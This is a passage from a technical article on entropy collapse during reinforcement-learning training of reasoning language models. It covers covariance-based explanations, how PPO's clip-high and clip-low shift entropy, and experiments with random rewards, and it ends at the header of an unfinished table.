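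In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven open models on mathematics and coding problems: five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, three Mistral models, two Llama models and DeepSeek-Math-7B. They used GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME, policy gradient algorithms that estimate advantages differently. They applied no KL penalty or entropy bonus and set the clip range to 0.2. In each round, they sampled eight responses to each of 512 prompts and discarded the prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong.

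Entropy fell sharply in every run and ended near zero. On average, 73% of the total entropy loss and 76% of the total accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and just over 93%. Because entropy ended near zero, the entropy percentages would be almost the same if measured against the starting entropy.

Plotting accuracy $R$ against entropy $H$ gave points close to the curve

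$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The formula fitted more than 200 points with two coefficients, $a$ and $b$. For Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO, RLOO and PRIME all produced the same curve, but changing the training data changed the curve. Within the Qwen2.5 family, $a$ and $b$ also varied smoothly with model size. Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and used it to predict the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding.

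At $H = 0$ the formula gives an accuracy of $b - a$, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling. Suppose a model scores 30% at an entropy of 0.5 and 50% at 0.1. Solving for the coefficients gives $a = 36.8$ and $b = 90.7$, so the predicted ceiling is about 54%. The model gained 20 points while losing four-fifths of its entropy, and losing the rest would add only about four more.

The formula is useful for forecasting a run that continues in the same way, but it doesn't show that losing entropy causes accuracy to rise. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, and any two such quantities lie near a smooth curve when plotted against each other. A straight line also fits the averages about as well as the exponential does. On average, 76% of the accuracy gain had occurred by the time 73% of the entropy was gone. For a starting entropy of 0.5, the formula predicts 78% and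 a straight line predicts 73%. The formula also can't hold for policies in general, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer has zero entropy too.

Interventions are a better test of causation. When Cui and colleagues added an entropy bonus, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't outperform the other runs. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy. Two methods that restrict updates on selected tokens raised both entropy and accuracy, but Cui and colleagues report no relationship between the entropy an intervention produced and the model's performance. They also caution that other groups, using different models or data from other policies, have seen different entropy patterns.

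### Why entropy falls

Entropy falls when training raises the logits of actions that are already likely. To see this, suppose an update changes the logit of each action by a small amount $\delta(a)$, whose average under the policy is $\bar\delta$. Each probability then changes by $\pi(a)(\delta(a) - \bar\delta)$. Since the changes in probability add up to zero, the change in entropy is

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\big(\delta(a)-\bar\delta\big)\log\pi(a) = -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\delta(a)\big)$$

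Cui and colleagues adapt this result from Jiacai Liu. Under the natural gradient, $\delta(a)$ is the step size times the advantage, so entropy falls when likely actions tend to have higher advantages.

Take two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.325. If the likely action pays 1 and the other pays 0, the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. The covariance is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times (\log 0.9 - \log 0.1) = 0.198$$

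so a natural-gradient step of size $\eta$ changes entropy by about $-0.198\eta$. If the unlikely action pays 1 instead, the advantages are −0.1 and 0.9, and entropy rises by about $0.198\eta$. For a step of 0.1, the exact changes are −0.0194 and +0.0201.

The rise in entropy is temporary. With steps of 0.1, the unlikely action becomes as likely as the other after 22 steps, and entropy peaks at $\log 2$. Further training lowers entropy because the rewarded action is now the more likely one. A model that starts with a mistaken preference therefore becomes more random before it becomes less so, while one that starts with mostly correct preferences loses entropy from the first step.

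If a policy's log-probabilities track its advantages, so that $\log\pi$ equals $A/\tau$ plus a constant, the covariance between the two is the variance of the advantages divided by $\tau$. This is positive whenever the advantages differ, so a natural-gradient step on reward alone then always lowers the policy's entropy. Falling entropy is therefore not evidence that log-probabilities have stopped tracking values. But training on reward alone does not fix the temperature $\tau$, which falls along with the entropy, as it did in the three-action problem.

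To check the formula on a real model, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, making only on-policy updates. They treated each whole response as one action, divided its log-probability by its length and calculated the covariance of this value with advantage within each prompt's group of responses. The covariance was largest early in training, when entropy fell fastest, and it stayed positive throughout. It was higher for prompts that the model usually answered correctly. So the more likely responses tended to be better, especially on easy problems. This is a much weaker result than log-probability being proportional to advantage, because the covariance can be positive even when differences in log-probability are far from proportional to differences in advantage.

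They write in their abstract that covariance and entropy change "matched exactly", but their evidence is that two curves have similar shapes over a run. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the covariance estimate with measured entropy changes at individual tokens. On three Qwen models, the correlation was between roughly zero and 0.05, compared with 0.39 to 0.42 for the paper's own estimate.

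The first-order formula is sound for a table of logits, but the per-token version compares each token's log-probability with the batch average instead of with the alternatives in its own state. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 and ten others have 0.05 each. Reinforcing the first token lowers entropy because it is already the most likely choice. But if the average log-probability in the batch is −0.3, this token's −0.69 is below average, so the per-token version predicts that entropy will rise. Hao and colleagues avoid this error by using the entropy of each state.

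### Rewarded and penalized tokens

Hao and colleagues describe collapse as the outcome of four competing effects. Rewarding likely tokens or penalizing unlikely ones lowers entropy, while rewarding unlikely tokens or penalizing likely ones raises it. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to an imbalance between updates that raise entropy and those that lower it.

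The imbalance can be slight. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues measured an average per-token covariance of 0.003. The half of the tokens with the highest values averaged 0.152, so the other half must have averaged about −0.146, nearly cancelling the first. The top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. With eight responses per prompt, a GRPO advantage can't exceed about 2.6, and a log-probability can't exceed zero, so values this large must come from very unlikely tokens in wrong responses unless average entropy was above 2.

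In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty, sampling 16 responses for each of 256 prompts per batch. Entropy ended at 0.015 in a run that used only tokens with advantages of zero or more, compared with 0.884 in a run that used only tokens with advantages of zero or less. Hao and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained on only correct or only wrong responses.

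Jin and colleagues explain this by pointing out that most sampled tokens are likely ones. Rewarding them concentrates the distribution further, and penalizing them spreads it out. The explanation seems natural, but it is incomplete, because on average over samples the two kinds of training push a prompt's probabilities in the same direction. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct response. The average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over all responses is zero, so

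$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}\nabla\log\pi\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}}\nabla\log\pi\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for responses of the stated kind and 0 for the rest. Reinforcing correct responses and suppressing wrong ones have the same average gradient, apart from a weight for each prompt. For a prompt that the model answers correctly 20% of the time, GRPO's normalization makes this weight 2 for the correct responses and 0.5 for the wrong ones. Training on wrong responses puts more weight on easy prompts. Since those had the higher covariances in Cui and colleagues' experiment, the average gradients would, if anything, predict a faster collapse there.

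The sixtyfold difference must therefore come from something the average leaves out, such as finite samples, repeated updates on the same batch, or clipping. (The two halves of PPO's clip affect entropy in opposite directions, according to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*.) With rewards of 1 and 0, training only on correct responses is equivalent to using a baseline of 0, and training only on wrong responses is equivalent to a baseline of 1. The result therefore fits Chung and colleagues' finding that entropy fell faster with lower baselines in much smaller problems.

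### Accuracy at different levels of entropy

If accuracy depended on losing entropy, models with very different final entropies should have very different scores. Jin and colleagues tested each model on five mathematics benchmarks with 64 responses per question. The table shows each model's entropy at the end of training, its average accuracy, and the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in 64 tries.

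| Training | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Correct at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch, 616 similar prompts | 0.024 | 45.1% | 69.6% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO with an adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Only advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
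| Only advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Every run roughly doubled the starting model's average accuracy of 20.4%. The differences in accuracy between runs are too small to show which method is best. The accuracies come from each run's best checkpoint on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, while the entropies come from the last step. Even so, final entropy varies by a factor of 60 and average accuracy by only about three points. Taking four updates per batch instead of one reduced entropy by 85%, and training on 616 prompts from a few clusters instead of all 17,000 reduced it by 80%. Neither change altered the reward for a correct answer, so a temperature inferred from these entropies would reflect the update schedule and the variety of the training data.

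The adaptive run is the clearest evidence that accuracy can improve without a loss of entropy. Jin and colleagues measured the starting model's entropy, about 0.37, and applied an entropy bonus whenever entropy was below that level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the threshold, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook the run without a bonus. Cui and colleagues' formula predicts that accuracy stays constant when entropy does. The formula therefore describes how entropy and accuracy tend to change together in unregularized training, but other runs can depart from it and reach similar or better scores.

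Keeping entropy up doesn't guarantee a good result either. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which studies training on few examples, reports that several methods kept entropy at moderate levels but scored well below the paper's own method. It argues that how entropy changes over time matters more than its level.

The relationship also varies by task. If a run followed the exponential formula exactly, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy would be −1. Jin and colleagues report −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, −0.15 to +0.42 on the mathematics benchmarks, and +0.63 on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following. Entropy's correlation with the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 tries was close to +0.6 on two of the mathematics benchmarks, AMC 2023 and Minerva, which suggests that variety helps most when a model gets many attempts.

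### Confidence in wrong answers

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses a higher average log-probability per token than its wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO both averages were higher and the gap between them was smaller. They call this miscalibration, meaning that the model's confidence no longer distinguishes well between right and wrong responses. A negative entropy coefficient of −0.001, which speeds up collapse, made the miscalibration worse. Positive coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced it, and 0.002 reduced it more.

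Part of this narrowing follows arithmetically from low entropy, although it looks like direct evidence against reading values from probabilities, since reward training should make correct responses more likely relative to wrong ones. The average log-probability of the tokens a model samples is minus its entropy. If entropy is 0.018 and about half of the sampled tokens belong to wrong responses, the average for those tokens can't be below about −0.036, because no log-probability is above zero. The same limit applies to tokens from correct responses, so the gap between the two averages can't exceed about 0.036 in either direction.

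A small per-token gap can add up to a large one over a whole response. With a KL penalty of 0.05, a correct response should gain 20 in log-probability relative to a wrong one, which is only 0.02 per token over 1,000 tokens. The comparison also uses new samples at each stage, and the wrong responses a trained model still produces are mostly ones to which it assigns high probability. Following a fixed set of responses through training would better show whether the correct ones had gained. In practice, though, a single response's average log-probability is a weaker guide to its correctness after training than before.

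### Where the remaining entropy is

A language model's entropy is concentrated at a few positions. For *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) sampled more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B as it worked on AIME problems. About 51% of the tokens had entropy below 0.01, and 20% had entropy above 0.672. The low-entropy half therefore contributed at most about 0.005 to the average entropy, while the top fifth contributed at least 0.13.

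The high-entropy positions were often where the reasoning could change direction, and Wang and colleagues call the tokens there forks. Typical forks were "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", while word endings and parts of formulas had low entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also found higher entropy at connecting words such as "first", "because" and "however".

To find out where this pattern comes from, Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO, the GRPO variant with a higher upper clipping threshold. They generated responses with the final model, calculated the entropy at every position under earlier versions of the model, and compared which positions were in the top 20%. The overlap with the base model was 98.9% at step 16 and still 86.7% at step 1,360, when training had converged. Two unrelated choices of positions would overlap by only 20%, so training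 left the model uncertain at mostly the same positions as before.

That result doesn't apply directly to collapsed models, because the run used a countermeasure, the higher clipping threshold, and the tokens that started with the most entropy tended to gain more. In a model with an average entropy of 0.018, at most 2.7% of positions can have an entropy above 0.672, so the forks must have lost most of their entropy. Their ranking might survive such a loss, but this experiment didn't test that. It also compared only the amount of uncertainty, so the model could have reversed its preference between two tokens at a fork without affecting the overlap.

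Still, the entropy inherited from the base model matters for inferring values. High entropy at a position after training may only mean that the base model was uncertain there and that the reward never favored one option over another.

The choices at forks affect accuracy. When Wang and colleagues reduced the sampling temperature only at forks, AIME scores fell much more than when they reduced it everywhere else. They also trained models using gradients from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 63.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.8% when trained on all tokens, while the 8-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks barely changed. Models trained on only the other 80% did much worse. Much of what the models learned from the reward therefore seems to concern the forks.

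### Different words and different answers

These experiments don't show that the uncertainty at a particular fork matters. Suppose a model continues with "However" 60% of the time and "So" 40% of the time. The entropy is 0.673 whether or not the choice affects reward. If the model goes on to a correct answer 70% of the time after either word, the choice affects only the wording, and the probabilities contain no information about reward. If it succeeds 90% of the time after "However" and 50% after "So", the choice matters a great deal.

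For whole responses, we can separate the two kinds of variation exactly. Each response has one final answer, so

$$H(\text{response}) = H(\text{answer}) + H(\text{response}\,|\,\text{answer})$$

The first term on the right is uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the variety of wordings and methods that lead to the same answer. An average token entropy of 0.018 over 1,000 tokens gives a total of 18, which is the entropy of a uniform choice among 66 million responses. If the model gave four answers equal probability, the first term would be $\log 4$, or 1.39, and the other 16.6 would come from variety among responses with the same answer.

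Token entropy thus mostly measures how much a model's wording varies. Jin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between entropy and the share of distinct word sequences in a model's responses. Entropy can collapse while the model still gives different answers to the same problem. A checkpoint from their GRPO run with four updates per batch, which ended at an entropy of 0.018, solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 tries. Its average accuracy across all 30 was 31%, so it was right about half the time on those 19.

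Semantic entropy measures variation in meaning more directly than token entropy does, by grouping sampled responses that mean the same thing and calculating the entropy over the groups. A model that gives one correct answer in many different wordings has a semantic entropy of zero, however high its token entropy. For mathematics problems, it is enough to group responses by final answer, which also lets us compare each group's probability with its reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses both kinds of entropy in training.

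## What the clip does to likely and unlikely actions

Jin and colleagues trained one model only on rewarded tokens and another only on penalized tokens, and the two models' entropies differed sixtyfold. PPO's clip is one possible cause, because it has separate limits for rewarded and penalized tokens. The clip also restricts unlikely actions much more than likely ones, so it can change log-probabilities for reasons unrelated to value.

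### When the clip acts

Each sampled action contributes the gradient $\rho A\,\nabla\log\pi$, where $\rho$ is the probability ratio and $A$ is the advantage, unless it is clipped. Clip-high removes this gradient when the advantage is positive and the ratio is above $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$, and clip-low removes it when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below $1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}$.

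*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports that clipping performed extremely badly without the minimum in PPO's loss. Without the minimum, clipping also removes the gradient that would correct an action whose probability has moved in the wrong direction.

The clip doesn't cap any probability. A large update can push an action's probability ratio past the bound, and other samples or the optimizer's momentum can then push it further. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, which sets the upper bound at 1.2, Wang, He and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all their benchmark tasks. They also proved that the policy can move arbitrarily far in KL divergence while the sampled action's ratio stays within bounds. With three actions, for instance, the probability of an unsampled action can fall to zero.

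The clip has no effect on the first update after sampling, so it matters only when training makes several updates per batch. Jin and colleagues' run with one update per batch still lost most of its entropy, so entropy can fall a lot without clipping. Their run with four updates per batch lost more, but it also updated the policy more times, so the comparison doesn't isolate the clip's effect.

### Different limits for different probabilities

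The table shows the bounds for three tokens when $\epsilon$ is 0.2 on both sides, and how far each token's logit has to move to reach them if the other logits stay fixed.

| Starting probability | Upper bound | Logit change to reach it | Lower bound | Logit change to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | +0.18 | 0.008 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.41 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | unreachable | 0.72 | −1.25 |

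With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at probability 0.01 gets no further upward push from its own samples once it reaches 0.012. A token that starts above 0.83 never reaches its upper bound, because that bound is greater than 1. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) notes that the upper bound lets a token's probability rise by at most $\epsilon$ times its old value. *BandPO* (2026) calls fixed bounds vacuous for the most likely tokens, while for rare tokens the room to rise shrinks toward zero.

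Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University found a practical remedy before anyone had worked out the theory for language models. In *DAPO* (2025), they report that entropy fell quickly under ordinary PPO and GRPO, and that some groups of sampled responses became nearly identical. The tokens that reached the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2, as the argument about unequal room predicts. They raised $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ from 0.2 to 0.28 and called the change "clip-higher". The name is confusing because the change makes clip-high act less often. They left $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2 because they expected a larger value to drive the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

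In a single round, the change only moves the limit for a token with probability 0.01 from 0.012 to 0.0128, but the limits compound. A token that reaches its bound every time needs 13 rounds to rise from 0.01 to 0.1 under the old limit and 10 under the new one. With the higher bound, entropy stayed higher and the samples were more varied. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 36% to 38% when the higher bound was added to a run that already ignored overlong responses. This gain is small compared with differences between training runs, so the effect on entropy is better supported. In a separate comparison, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that clip-higher reduced entropy collapse, as did an entropy bonus that switches on only when entropy is below a target.

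The idea has a precedent outside language models. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) argues that a constant clip range harms exploration. Its method widens the range adaptively within a limit on KL divergence.

### How clipping changes entropy

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025, revised in 2026), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effect of the clip from the effect of the reward. They study a softmax table and calculate how entropy changes in one update. Let $S(a) = -\log\pi(a|s) - H(s)$, which is positive for tokens that are less likely than a typical sample from the policy and negative for the most likely ones. For the natural gradient, the change is approximately

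$$\Delta H \approx \eta d\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[A S] + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(-A,0)\,S\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{low}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\max(A,0)\,S\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{high}}\big]\Big)$$

$d$ is the expected number of visits to the state, and the indicators $\mathbf{1}_{\text{low}}$ and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{high}}$ are 1 for tokens whose ratios have passed the lower and upper bounds. The first term, the change without clipping, is the covariance formula again. The second and third terms cancel the contributions that clipping removes. Park and colleagues derive a similar formula for the plain gradient.

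Suppose three tokens start with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and the third has just reached its upper bound of 0.012. If its advantage is 1, another update on that token would raise entropy by 0.049 times the step size, but clip-high prevents this. If an unlikely token at its lower bound has a negative advantage, another update would reduce its probability further and lower entropy, but clip-low prevents this. So when the clipped tokens are unlikely, clip-high lowers entropy relative to the unclipped update and clip-low raises it.

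To guarantee this, Park and colleagues assume that in every state the model visits, one token has a probability of at least $1-\delta_0$, for some small $\delta_0$ (the heavy-head assumption). They prove that after a single update on one sample of that top token, both effects have the stated signs. The proof first shows that the top token's ratio can't leave the clip range, so only the other tokens can be clipped. The ratio can't exceed $1/(1-\delta_0)$, for example, because probabilities can't exceed 1. The proof then shows that $S$ is positive for each of the other tokens, because their total probability is so small.

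To see how often the assumption holds, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K. The share of visited states in which the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 rose from 78% before training to 92% at step 360. Larger models had similar shares before any such training, ranging across five sets of questions from 85% to 92% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and from 66% to 82% for Llama3-70B-Instruct.

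But the theorem requires the top token to have a probability higher than 0.9. Its limit on $\delta_0$ shrinks as the vocabulary grows, and is about 0.013 for 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen2.5's vocabulary. The shares for a top token with a probability of at least 0.99 are therefore more relevant. They were 63% before training and 86% at step 360. Meeting the limit is sufficient but not necessary, since the proof covers the worst case, in which the remaining probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary.

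A more serious limitation is that the theorem excludes the forks, where most of a model's entropy is. Suppose a model continues with "However" 60% of the time and "So" 40% of the time. If "However" has a positive advantage and its probability passes the bound of 0.72, clip-high stops it from becoming even more likely. Here $S$ is −0.26, so clip-high raises entropy, the opposite of its effect in a heavy-headed state. The overall effect depends on which tokens it clips across all states, which has to be measured.

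The signs also may not hold for a policy that is close to uniform. All tokens then have nearly the same probability, so $S$ is near zero and removing a push barely changes entropy. Park and colleagues observed this in a randomly initialized 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose entropy varied by no more than 0.00006 over 30 passes through the data, whichever half of the clip was on. This is a weak test because a uniform policy has maximum entropy, and small updates of any kind hardly change entropy near its maximum.

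### Testing each half of the clip

The theorem assumes a tabular policy and simple gradient steps, but language-model training uses a neural network and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. To test whether the signs still hold, Park and colleagues saved Qwen2.5-3B models at three stages of training under three clip settings, with two batches of responses for each. They made one ordinary update, in which the clip can't act, and then made four copies of the model, the optimizer's state and the batch. Each copy took a second update with a different setting: neither half of the clip, only one half, only the other, or both. They then measured the entropy of all four models on the same text, about 397,000 response tokens. The table gives the average effect on entropy of switching on each half, in thousandths.

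| | Clip-low | Clip-high |
|---|---|---|
| Other half off | +0.54 | −1.57 |
| Other half on | +0.64 | −1.48 |

Both effects have the sign expected from the theory, and clip-high's is more than twice as large as clip-low's. Together they lowered entropy by about 0.00094 relative to an unclipped update. At that rate, clipping would remove 0.1 of entropy in a little over a hundred updates. This is the best evidence that the clip itself lowers entropy, because the four copies differed only in their clipping. However, it covers only the second update on each batch, and ratios can drift further from 1 on later updates.

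Park and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with true rewards, running each clip setting three times. They switched off clip-high by setting $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ to infinity and clip-low by setting $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ to 1. The table gives averages over four benchmarks and the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Clipping | Average accuracy | Correct at least once in 32 tries |
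|---|---|---|
| Both halves at 0.2 | 38.0% ± 1.0 | 53.5% ± 2.7 |
| No clip-high | 38.2% ± 3.1 | 58.5% ± 2.6 |
| No clip-low | 35.6% ± 1.8 | 50.2% ± 4.7 |

Removing clip-high raised the share of problems solved at least once by five percentage points, a little over twice the standard error of the difference. More than half of that gain came from AIME 2024, where the share rose from 26.3% to 38.2%. Average accuracy hardly changed. These results suggest that clip-high makes a model's answers somewhat less varied. Removing clip-low lowered the share by only about one standard error, which is too little to distinguish from chance with three runs, so there isn't enough evidence that clip-low preserves variety.

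In a similar experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model, removing clip-high raised entropy and removing clip-low lowered it. Without clip-high, however, entropy still fell when the rewards were true but rose when they were random. So true rewards also lower entropy, and the clip adds to or offsets that effect.

Park and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with 15 combinations of the two bounds and found that changing the bounds let them adjust entropy almost continuously. Entropy exploded at $\epsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.1$ for every upper bound they tried, but it didn't explode at 0.15. Runs with higher entropy solved more problems at least once in 32 tries, but average accuracy had no clear relationship with entropy.

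### Restoring the lost gradients

*CE-GPPO* (2025), by researchers at the video company Kuaishou, reaches a similar explanation by looking at which gradients the clip discards. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, most tokens outside the clip range were unlikely. Above the upper bound, the clip discards gradients that reward unlikely tokens and would have raised entropy, which favours entropy collapse. Below the lower bound, it discards gradients that penalise unlikely tokens and would have lowered entropy, which favours entropy explosion.

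Their method restores both kinds of gradient with separate weights, $\beta_1$ below the range and $\beta_2$ above it. Outside the range, $\beta_1(1-\epsilon)$ or $\beta_2(1+\epsilon)$ replaces the ratio in the gradient, which keeps the gradient from growing with the ratio. Setting both weights to zero gives ordinary PPO. Entropy fell faster with a large $\beta_1$ or a small $\beta_2$, as their explanation predicts. (One passage in the paper swaps the roles of the two weights, but its equations and experiments are consistent.)

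With $\beta_1 = 0.75$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 40.3% for GRPO and 48.7% for GRPO with clip-higher. Restoring only the gradients above the range made entropy rise early in training, without a clear gain in performance. The Kuaishou researchers also tested CISPO, which keeps the gradients of all tokens but limits their weights. Its performance and entropy both dropped sharply late in training. Keeping the gradients that clipping removes is therefore not enough to make training stable, and the balance between those above and below the range seems to matter.

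One objection is that clipping is too rare to matter. Chen and colleagues report that it usually affects less than 1% of tokens in GRPO training, and never more than 0.2% in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They calculate that, in their settings, the unclipped update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper clip. They conclude that clipping provides no useful learning signal for accuracy.

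The clip could still have a large effect on entropy. Cui and colleagues' measurements showed that most of the pushes in an update cancel in their effect on entropy, so a small correction can change the net effect if it nearly always acts in the same direction. Unlikely tokens also have large values of $S$, so each one that the clip catches has a larger effect on entropy. Chen and colleagues themselves found that clipping determined whether entropy rose or fell under random rewards.

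### Equal advantages, unequal updates

Reading values from log-ratios relies on the sum of natural-gradient updates, which change the logits of two actions with equal advantages by the same amount and so keep the ratio of their probabilities constant. The clip would preserve this ratio if every update used the exact advantages of all actions. Equal logit changes multiply both probabilities by the same factor, so both actions would reach the clipping bound together, however likely each was.

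In practice, a policy is trained only on the actions it samples. Suppose a state has a common good action with probability 0.60, a rare good action with probability 0.01 and a bad action with probability 0.39. The reward is 1 for either good action and 0 for the bad one, so both good actions have an advantage of 0.39. Each round samples eight actions and makes many small natural-gradient updates on them, with step sizes adding up to 0.2. Without clipping, each good action's logit rises by 0.078 per round on average. The common action's logit rises in small, regular increments. The rare action is sampled in only 7.7% of rounds, so its logit has to rise by about 0.98 in those rounds to reach the same average.

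With a bound of 1.2, the rare action's logit can rise by only about 0.19 in such a round, so its average gain falls from 0.078 to 0.014. The common action never reaches its bound, so it gains more than five times as much as the rare action, although the two are equally good. The log-ratio between them grows by about 0.06 per round, and anyone who reads it as a value difference would conclude that the common action is better. Raising the bound to 1.28 increases the rare action's average gain only to 0.019. The bound would have to be about 2.6 to leave a single draw of the rare action unclipped. PPO's plain gradient steps already favour common actions, and the clip adds to this.

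The clip can also remove the effect of a difference in advantage. If two rare actions have advantages of 0.5 and 1 and both reach the upper bound in the same round, each gains the same 0.18 in log-probability, so their log-ratio doesn't change even though the second action is better.

Clipping can change a token's probability even when its advantage averages zero. Suppose a rare token's advantage is positive in one round and equally negative in the next, and the token reaches its bound both times. Its probability is multiplied by $1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$, a loss of 4%. With an upper bound of 1.28, it would instead gain 2.4%. Equal limits on the logarithm of the ratio would remove this drift. Schulman and colleagues found that clipping in log space performed no better, but they compared rewards and did not test whether log-probabilities reflected values.

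An observer can subtract a known starting policy or correct for a known temperature, but the clip's effect is harder to undo. It depends on which actions training happened to sample in each round and how far their ratios had moved. Neither the final policy nor the training settings contain that history. Making only one update per batch avoids the problem.

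## Random rewards: entropy changes when no answer is better

When a model trains on true rewards, its entropy can fall because some answers are better than others, because of how the algorithm updates the model, or both. Researchers can remove the first cause by giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability, instead of checking the answer.

Random rewards provide a clean test of whether a change in entropy reflects value. If a coin flip decides each reward, every response has an expected reward of 0.5, so every token has an advantage of zero. If the objective includes an entropy bonus, the soft-optimal policy is uniform at every temperature. If it includes a KL penalty instead, the best policy is the reference model, however small the coefficient. If it includes neither, all policies are equally good and the exact gradient is zero, so training should leave the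 model unchanged. If a model becomes more certain under these rewards, the training procedure must have caused the change, and reading the new log-probabilities as values would suggest preferences that have no basis in the reward.

With random rewards, individual updates are still about as large as usual. In a group of 16 responses, about half get a reward of 1 by luck. GRPO reinforces those and penalizes the rest, with advantages close to 1 and −1. Each response is as likely to have a positive advantage as a negative one, so we might expect the updates to cancel out over a long run. This depends on subtracting the group average. Without a baseline, a random reward could only reinforce a response or leave it alone, and the policy could settle on one answer by luck, as it did with the two equally good actions in the earlier example.

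### Runs with coin-flip rewards

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on GSM8K questions with coin-flip rewards, groups of eight responses and a clip range of 0.2 on both sides. They made 16 updates per batch of responses, so the clip could act on all but the first. Entropy fell in both models. It also fell in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, for which they set the clip range to 0.1 on both sides because training converged slowly. Entropy also fell with every other random reward they tried on the Qwen model, including biased coin flips that gave a reward 30% or 70% of the time and draws from a normal distribution.

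Raising $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ or lowering $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ increased entropy, and the opposite changes reduced it. The paper's theory predicts both effects. With random rewards, the reward's own contribution to the entropy change averages to zero, so only the two clipping terms remain.

With equal bounds, clip-high had the larger effect, probably because a rare token that reaches one bound and then the other ends up less likely than it was at the start.

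Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 didn't remove the effects of the clip. The best policy under that penalty is the reference model, so entropy should have returned to its starting level whatever the clip bounds were. The coefficient was evidently too small to keep the policy close to the reference model.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in December 2025 on a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with groups of 16 responses and no KL penalty. Entropy fell steadily with a clip range of 0.2 and rose without clipping. Park and colleagues' account fits the fall but not the rise, because their first-order theory predicts no change in entropy without clipping.

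### The second-order effect of random updates

When rewards are coin flips, the advantage is independent of the response, so its covariance with log-probability is zero on average. To first order, the covariance formula therefore predicts no average change in entropy, though a single update can still raise or lower it.

They don't cancel exactly, because entropy is a curved function of the logits. Take two actions with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, and let $z = \log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$ be the gap between their logits. Entropy is highest at $z = 0$ and levels off towards zero on either side. Its slope is $-\beta(1-\beta)z$, and differentiating once more gives

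$$H''(z) = -\beta(1-\beta)\big[1 + (1-2\beta)\,z\big]$$

A random update moves $z$ up or down with equal probability. If the move has variance $v$, the average change in entropy is about $\frac12 v H''(z)$. Near the peak, a move in either direction lowers entropy. Far from the peak, a move towards it raises entropy by more than an equal move away lowers it. The table shows this for moves of 0.5.

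| Probability of the likelier action | Entropy | After the gap widens | After the gap narrows | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
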